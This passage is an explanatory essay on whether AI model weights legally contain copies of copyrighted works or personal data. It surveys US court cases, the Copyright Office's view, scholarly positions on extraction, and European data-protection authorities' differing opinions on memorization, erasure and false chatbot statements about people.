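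*Bartz* is therefore not authority on whether weights are copies. The judge assumed extensive memorization and still ruled for the developer on training. A Munich court applied American law to Suno's training and reached the opposite result on fair use.

### The New York Times and Thomson Reuters

The New York Times's case against OpenAI and Microsoft is more likely to raise the question directly, because the newspaper alleges both that the weights encode its articles and that ChatGPT has reproduced them. The newspaper's prompts were the openings of its articles, from one sentence to several paragraphs long. In one example, which Cooper and Grimmelmann reprint, GPT-4 continued an investigative article on New York's taxi industry for several paragraphs with only small changes, such as "key initiatives" for "priorities", and left out a sentence about Mayor Bill de Blasio.

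In 2025, a federal court in New York refused to dismiss claims that outputs of the defendants' models were substantially similar to the plaintiffs' works. It made a similar ruling that year in the combined litigation against OpenAI. Both rulings concern outputs, and the court did not decide in either one whether the weights are a copy.

The Third Circuit's 2026 decision in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* also doesn't settle whether a model is a copy. Ross, a defunct startup, had used Thomson Reuters's summaries of points of law to train a competing research tool. The dispute was about copying for training, not what remained in the finished system. The appeals court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Lawyers still expect litigants to test the court's reasoning in generative AI cases.

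### The Copyright Office's view

In a pre-publication version of its report on AI training, released in May 2025, the US Copyright Office sees "a strong argument" that copying a model's weights reproduces the works the model has memorized. The weights are fixed because they are lists of numbers that don't change without further training. Software can generate a memorized work from the weights, so people can perceive the work with the aid of a machine.

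The Office's example was the photograph of Ann Graham Lotz that Stable Diffusion reproduced from her name alone. The Office also compared weights with JPEG files, which store a picture as numbers describing a series of waves.

The Office agreed with the distinction between *Andersen* and *Kadrey*. The weights are an infringing copy only if the model has retained a substantial amount of the work's protected expression, so using the work in training is not enough. If the model has retained that much, anyone who copies the weights may be infringing, including people who had no part in training it.

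This reading follows the statute closely, but courts don't have to accept it, and Lemley and Cooper object that the Office cites no case to support it. The Office also doesn't say how easy it must be to get a work out of a model for the model to count as a copy, which is the main point scholars disagree on.

### Three positions on extraction

Cooper and Grimmelmann take the broadest view, arguing that a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it under copyright law. Because memorization happens during training, the copy exists before anyone enters a prompt. They leave open whether such a copy infringes.

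Lemley and Cooper give much the same technical account, since Cooper is an author of both papers, but they expect courts to adopt a narrower rule, that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. Llama 3.1 70B fails this test for *Sandman Slim* but meets it for *Harry Potter* and *1984*, hundreds of pages of which it generated almost word for word when prompted with the first sentence.

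The difficult cases are those in between, where the model produces a work only once in hundreds or thousands of attempts. If 999 of 1,000 outputs are new text, nobody would say that the model had stored those 999 in advance, so Lemley and Cooper think it may be wrong to say that it had stored the one that matches a book. They compare the model to Microsoft Word, which can produce *Hamlet* but does not contain it, because the typist must supply every word.

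Two precedents involve works that change, but neither fits model weights well. In 2011, an appeal court held that a garden was too changeable to be fixed, as copyright law requires. Unlike the garden, weights stay the same from one prompt to the next. In a 1998 case about a video game, another court found that new levels made by players infringed because they called up the game's own images. Those images were stored in an ordinary form, so the court did not have to ask whether a work existed only as a set of probabilities.

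Lemley and Cooper acknowledge a serious problem with the argument about the 999 other outputs. The memorized passage might have a probability of one in 1,000 while each of the others has a probability of one in 100 million. The passage would then be 100,000 times as probable as any alternative because the model was trained on it. The comparison with Word fails here because the user doesn't supply the missing words.

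The number of attempts also depends on the extraction method. Random sampling may need a thousand attempts to produce a passage that beam search finds on the first. Under a test based on ease of extraction, a model could become a copy because someone invented a better search method, even though its weights had not changed. Lemley and Cooper accept that the answer will vary with the state of extraction research. Their paper treats easy extraction both as evidence of a copy and as what makes something a copy. A varying answer makes sense if extraction is only evidence, but it is awkward if ease of extraction determines whether the model is a copy.

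Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, argue that even successful extraction does not by itself establish that the model holds a copy. They accept that the weights encode information about the training data. In their view, whether people can retrieve information has mattered more in law than whether it is present. They doubt, for example, that an encrypted PDF is a copy if nobody has the key, even though it holds as much information as the original.

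They add that the experimenter often supplies prior knowledge during extraction, which makes it unlike opening a PDF. Researchers extracted parts of *The Great Gatsby*, for example, by prompting models with other parts of it. Haviv and colleagues compare extraction to reconstructing pictures from brain scans. The scans contain information about what a person saw, but a separate program, trained on many other pictures, fills in what is missing.

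Lemley and Cooper reply that when a language model reproduces a book, the model itself generates the words, and no separate program fills the gaps. The control experiments support them, because when Llama was given passages from books it could not have been trained on, it did not reproduce the rest.

In the clearest cases, the PDF comparison also supports treating the model as a copy. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 70B and standard decoding software, and the "key" to *Harry Potter* was a fragment of its first sentence. The objection is stronger for passages that no one could realistically extract, such as those with an extraction probability of 10⁻²¹.

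Haviv and colleagues also argue from volition. American courts usually hold someone directly liable for copying only if that person did something to cause the copy. In the 2008 television case, the court held that subscribers, not the cable company, made the recordings by pressing the record button. But this argument concerns who is responsible for a copy, and nobody doubted that the recordings were copies. It might help a developer who never intended the model to memorize a book, but it doesn't show that the book is absent from the weights.

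The table shows how the three positions apply to different cases.

| Case | Cooper and Grimmelmann | Lemley and Cooper | Haviv and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter*, from a few words | Copy | Copy | Extraction alone does not prove it |
| A long passage, about once in 1,000 attempts | Copy | Probably not, unless another method retrieves it easily | Extraction alone does not prove it |
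| *Sandman Slim*, with almost nothing extractable | No evidence of a copy | Not a copy | No evidence of a copy |

Cooper and Grimmelmann's position fits the wording of the statute best, because the definition depends on whether people *can* reproduce the work, not on how often they succeed. Lemley and Cooper's may better predict how courts will rule, since judges will be reluctant to recognize a copy that users almost never see. Haviv and colleagues are right that a claimant has to rule out the prompt and the experimenter's knowledge as sources of the text, but well-designed experiments already do this.

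### Liability, fair use and destruction

If the weights are a copy, making them can infringe copyright even if no user ever extracts the work, and so can making each further copy of the file. The consequences would be greatest for developers who release their weights. The Copyright Office cites a count of more than six million downloads in one month for a single version of Llama 3. A company that keeps its model on its own servers makes far fewer copies. Lemley and Cooper see no good policy reason to treat open models more harshly, but they think a strict application of the law leads to that result.

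The developer could still have a defence. A court might treat a copy that is very hard to extract as too trivial to matter, as courts have done with artworks briefly visible in the background of a film, though this would be a new use of that doctrine. A court might also find that the copy in the weights is fair use, for the same reasons as training. One difference is that the model, unlike the training dataset, is usually a commercial product or the basis of one.

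If the developer has no defence, a court can award damages and, under section 503 of the Copyright Act, order the destruction of infringing copies. The New York Times has asked for the destruction of "all GPT or other LLM models and training sets that incorporate Times Works". Section 503 also covers "articles by means of which such copies or phonorecords may be reproduced". A newspaper that proved a model's outputs were infringing could therefore ask for the model's destruction even if the court regarded the weights only as instructions for making a copy.

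Judges may order a model destroyed but don't have to, and Lemley and Cooper think there are good reasons not to. Destroying a model because it memorized some articles would also destroy everything else it can do. Removing only the memorized works is difficult because existing unlearning methods often hide text without erasing it. Licensing those works would require finding them first, which takes a lot of computation. Cooper and colleagues used more than a year of processor time to test about 0.1% of the books in Books3, which is a small part of Llama's training data.

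In 2025, Anthropic agreed to settle with the *Bartz* authors for $1.5 billion and to destroy the pirated book files it had downloaded. The settlement did not require it to destroy any models.

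## European data protection authorities on personal data in models

Unlike copyright, data protection law covers information about people however it is worded. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to see the personal data an organization holds about them, to have errors corrected and, in some circumstances, to have the data erased. These rights may extend to a model's weights if the weights contain personal data. Otherwise, they cover only the training dataset, the prompts and the outputs.

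European authorities reached different conclusions in 2024 about whether models store personal data. In July, the data protection authority (DPA) of the German state of Hamburg concluded that language models do not. In December, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, concluded that some models do and that each one needs its own assessment. The experiments that extracted training data from models support the Board's conclusion.

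### Hamburg's argument from tokens

The Hamburg DPA's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) begins by explaining how a model splits text into tokens. The name "Mia Müller" becomes four tokens: "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model has no entry for the whole name. It has learned relations between tokens, for example that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does ("Mühe" is German for "effort"). The DPA considers this a pattern of the German language, not information about a woman called Mia Müller.

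The legal part of Hamburg's argument is that personal data must "relate" to an identifiable person. Hamburg compares tokens with items from earlier cases at the EU's Court of Justice, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each of those points to a particular person or to something that person owns or uses, whereas a token such as "ller" does not. Hamburg therefore concludes that nothing in the weights relates to a person, so it doesn't matter how easily someone could identify a person with the model's help.

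This argument holds for "Mia Müller" but not for everything a model learns. The letter M in an address book doesn't identify anyone, but an entry does because its letters are in a particular order. A model's weights determine how probable each order of tokens is. Many German texts contain "Müller", so a high probability for "ller" after "Mü" reveals nothing about one person. A high probability for a particular phone number after a particular name is different, because it doesn't follow from any rule of German.

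Hamburg also rejects a comparison with encryption, because a key recovers an encrypted text completely, while no key recovers all of a model's training data. That difference is real, but a file with one person's details contains personal data even if millions of other people are missing from it. Recovery doesn't have to be exact either. A JPEG of someone's face is personal data even though it discards some of the original picture.

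According to the Hamburg authority, the Danish authority had reached the same conclusion in 2023 by comparing a model to a statistical report. A report of totals and averages usually reveals nothing about individuals, but it can reveal information about someone who is the only person in a category.

### The Board's test for an anonymous model

The Irish authority had asked the Board whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous, meaning outside the GDPR. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answers that it is not. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters as mathematical objects that differ from the original records but retain their information. A model counts as anonymous only if both of these are insignificant for every person in the training data:

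- the likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model, including by methods that succeed only with some probability
- the likelihood that someone could obtain the data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

The test applies to every person, so a model can fail it even if the average risk is low. If a model has memorized the phone numbers of 100 of the 100 million people in its training data, the average risk is one in a million, but the model fails the test because of those 100.

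Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is "reasonably likely" to use. Relevant factors include cost, time, available technology and any additional information a person could obtain. A model that anyone can download therefore needs stronger protection against data extraction than one that only a company's employees can use. The test resembles the one Lemley and Cooper propose for copyright, since both depend on how easily someone can extract the data. But the Board's test covers unintended access and future technology, and it sets no minimum number of attempts.

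Data protection law also covers much more than verbatim recitation. A person's date of birth is personal data however it is worded, so the experiments in which models learned facts about invented people are as relevant here as the extraction of books. Even a correct guess that someone was in the training data can reveal something about them, for example if everyone in the data was a patient at one hospital.

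The European Data Protection Board says that a model designed to answer questions about specific people with personal data from its training cannot be anonymous. Most general-purpose chatbots can give a head of government's date of birth without a web search, so their models probably do not count as anonymous. That does not mean the models contain data about everyone in the training set.

National authorities must take "utmost account" of the opinion, so it carries more weight than Hamburg's discussion paper. Germany's federal data protection commissioner (BfDI, 2025) has since written that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

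### A string from one document

Hamburg and the Board both cite a GPT-2 study in which researchers extracted random strings that each came from a single training document. Hamburg uses it to show that memorization is hard to discover, while the Board treats it as evidence that extraction is possible.

The strings contradict Hamburg's claim that training leaves only general patterns drawn from the data as a whole. Hamburg notes that a model's output can match training data by coincidence, but coincidence can explain only common names and phrases, not 87 random characters. Hamburg also associates such reproduction with models fine-tuned for specific tasks, but GPT-2 was not fine-tuned in this way.

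Hamburg's stronger argument is about the effort extraction takes. Under the Court of Justice's case law, a means of identification does not count if it is illegal or takes a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour. Nasr and colleagues spent only $200 on extracting text from ChatGPT, but the Hamburg DPA replies that this paid for 25 million queries, not the researchers' expertise or the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of web data.

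These costs matter less to someone looking for one person's details. At the price Hamburg gives, 3,000 queries would cost less than three cents and have a 95% chance of producing a passage that has a 0.1% chance of appearing on each query. Someone checking whether a model can output their own phone number doesn't need nine terabytes of data to verify the answer. Hamburg adds that bypassing a developer's safeguards might be a crime in Germany, but someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer may have no safeguards to bypass.

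The strings do not prove that a model contains personal data, because a random string need not relate to anyone. The 32 sets of contact details from the same study are more direct evidence. The strings also do not show that a model will retain a detail that appears only once in its training data, since even the rarest string appeared about 120 times during training.

The law firm VISCHER (2024) takes a position between those of the two authorities. It argues that a model contains only the few personal data it memorized because they occurred often, and that retrieving them depends on the prompt. This fits the experiments well if "often" refers to the number of repetitions, not the number of documents. Someone's address repeated under every message on a long forum page could be in the weights even if no other page mentions it. Removing duplicate documents would not prevent this, so a developer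 who takes only that step cannot establish that a model is anonymous.

### What a developer has to show

Under the EDPB's opinion, the developer has to document why a model is anonymous. If the authority isn't convinced by the documents, it can find that the developer has breached the GDPR's duty of accountability. The table lists some of the evidence the EDPB suggests and how well each kind supports a claim of anonymity, given the experiments on memorization.

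| Evidence | How far it goes |
|---|---|
| Selecting and filtering the training data | Reduces the personal data that the model can memorize, but filters miss some |
| Differential privacy during training | Limits the effect of each example on the weights, usually at some cost in accuracy |
| Filters on outputs | Make queries less likely to succeed, but don't protect against someone who has the weights |
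| Ratio of training data to parameters | Limits how much the model can store on average, but not what it stores about one person |
| Tests with known attacks | Show resistance only to those attacks |

The French authority, CNIL, turned this into a procedure in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). A developer first looks for signs that memorization is likely, such as names and addresses in the data, rare cases, duplicates, or many parameters relative to the amount of data. A developer who finds such signs usually has to attack the model, starting with the easiest methods. The absence of these signs does not prove that the model has memorized nothing.

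One of CNIL's examples is a hospital that trains a language model on public text and then fine-tunes it on medical reports. Simple prompts extract personal data from the public text. The hospital can either assume the medical reports are equally easy to extract or test this with stronger attacks. The choice matters because the two datasets call for different safeguards.

Another example is a model that predicts the risk of lung cancer and cannot output text. If few patients in its training data come from a particular area, its predictions might reveal whether one of them has the disease. Such a model could fail the anonymity test even if a copyright court would find no copy in it.

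CNIL also distinguishes the model from the system around it. Even if a model is not anonymous, the GDPR may not apply to the use of the whole system if its filters and access controls are strong enough and users cannot access the model itself. If someone later extracts personal data, the developer may have to report a data breach within 72 hours. In serious cases, CNIL may require the developer to retrain or remove the model.

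The Board is also changing its general guidance on anonymity. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) reports that, under the Board's draft guidelines of July 2026, the same data can be personal for one organization and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. A weights file might then be personal data for its developer but not for a customer who can only send it filtered queries. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) reports that information can also be anonymous because it does not "relate" to an individual. Hamburg makes this kind of argument, but it would still have to explain the extracted contact details.

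### False statements about people

The Austrian privacy organization noyb has filed two complaints about false information from ChatGPT. The second concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the complaint (noyb, 2025), ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder the third, and was serving 21 years in prison. The crimes and the prison sentence were invented, but Holmen does have three sons and comes from Trondheim, the town in the story.

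A false statement like this is much weaker evidence of what the weights contain than a recited record. Researchers can compare a recited address and phone number with the training data, but the murder story has no known original. A model can produce such a story by combining a Norwegian name with the usual contents of crime reports, without having stored anything about Holmen.

The true details might be evidence of memorization, but they could also be lucky guesses, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities. A single conversation isn't enough to tell which, but someone could test this by asking the same model many times about Holmen and about invented people with Norwegian names. If Trondheim and three sons came up far more often for Holmen than for the invented people, the weights probably linked those details to him, unless his account or earlier messages had supplied them.

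Some false statements contain traces of real data. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* describes an earlier case in which a chatbot confused a man with the criminal cases he had written about. The weights had presumably linked his name to those crimes correctly, but the model got his role wrong. The incorrect date of birth in noyb's first complaint could also be a guess or an error copied from a website. A memorized error would tend to recur in most attempts, while a guess would be more likely to vary.

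Holmen's legal claim does not depend on where the output came from, because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and the output was about him. The EDPB says that inaccurate data a model infers statistically can also be personal data. The Hamburg authority would let people demand corrections to a chatbot's outputs, but holds that the duty of accuracy does not apply to the model itself.

### Correcting and erasing data in the weights

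noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the story and fine-tune its model so that it gives accurate results about Holmen. If the story was a guess, the weights may hold no record of it to delete. Fine-tuning the model on correct facts would also add personal data about a private individual. Training it to say that it doesn't know him would avoid this and would probably serve him better.

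Data that a model has memorized is hard to erase. OpenAI responded to the complaint about the date of birth by saying that it could not correct the data and could only block it on certain prompts, according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025). noyb objects that the GDPR applies to data a company holds internally as well as to data it shows users. It also says that, as far as anyone knows, only retraining the whole model would make erasure certain. The unlearning experiments largely support this, since existing methods often hide information that further training can bring back.

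Under Hamburg's position, model weights hold no personal data, so nobody can demand its erasure from them. This also means that a company may use a model even if the developer trained it unlawfully. Under the Board's opinion, a company that deploys someone else's model should check whether the developer processed personal data unlawfully, unless the model is anonymous.

EU lawmakers are considering the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law proposed by the European Commission. It would require developers to remove sensitive data, such as health information, if they find it in a model. If removing the data would mean re-engineering the model, the developer could instead keep it out of outputs and away from third parties. The Commission's explanation, quoted by Pinsent Masons' news service Out-Law, refers to data "memorised in the AI system or AI model".

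KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the EU's member states agreed on a similar rule in October 2026. Developers would have to delete sensitive data or, if that is technically impossible, stop it from appearing in outputs. The rule would make blocking, which OpenAI offered for the date of birth, a lawful substitute for erasure in some cases. It would also contradict Hamburg's view, because a duty to remove data from a model makes sense only if models can contain it. The proposal is not yet law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.
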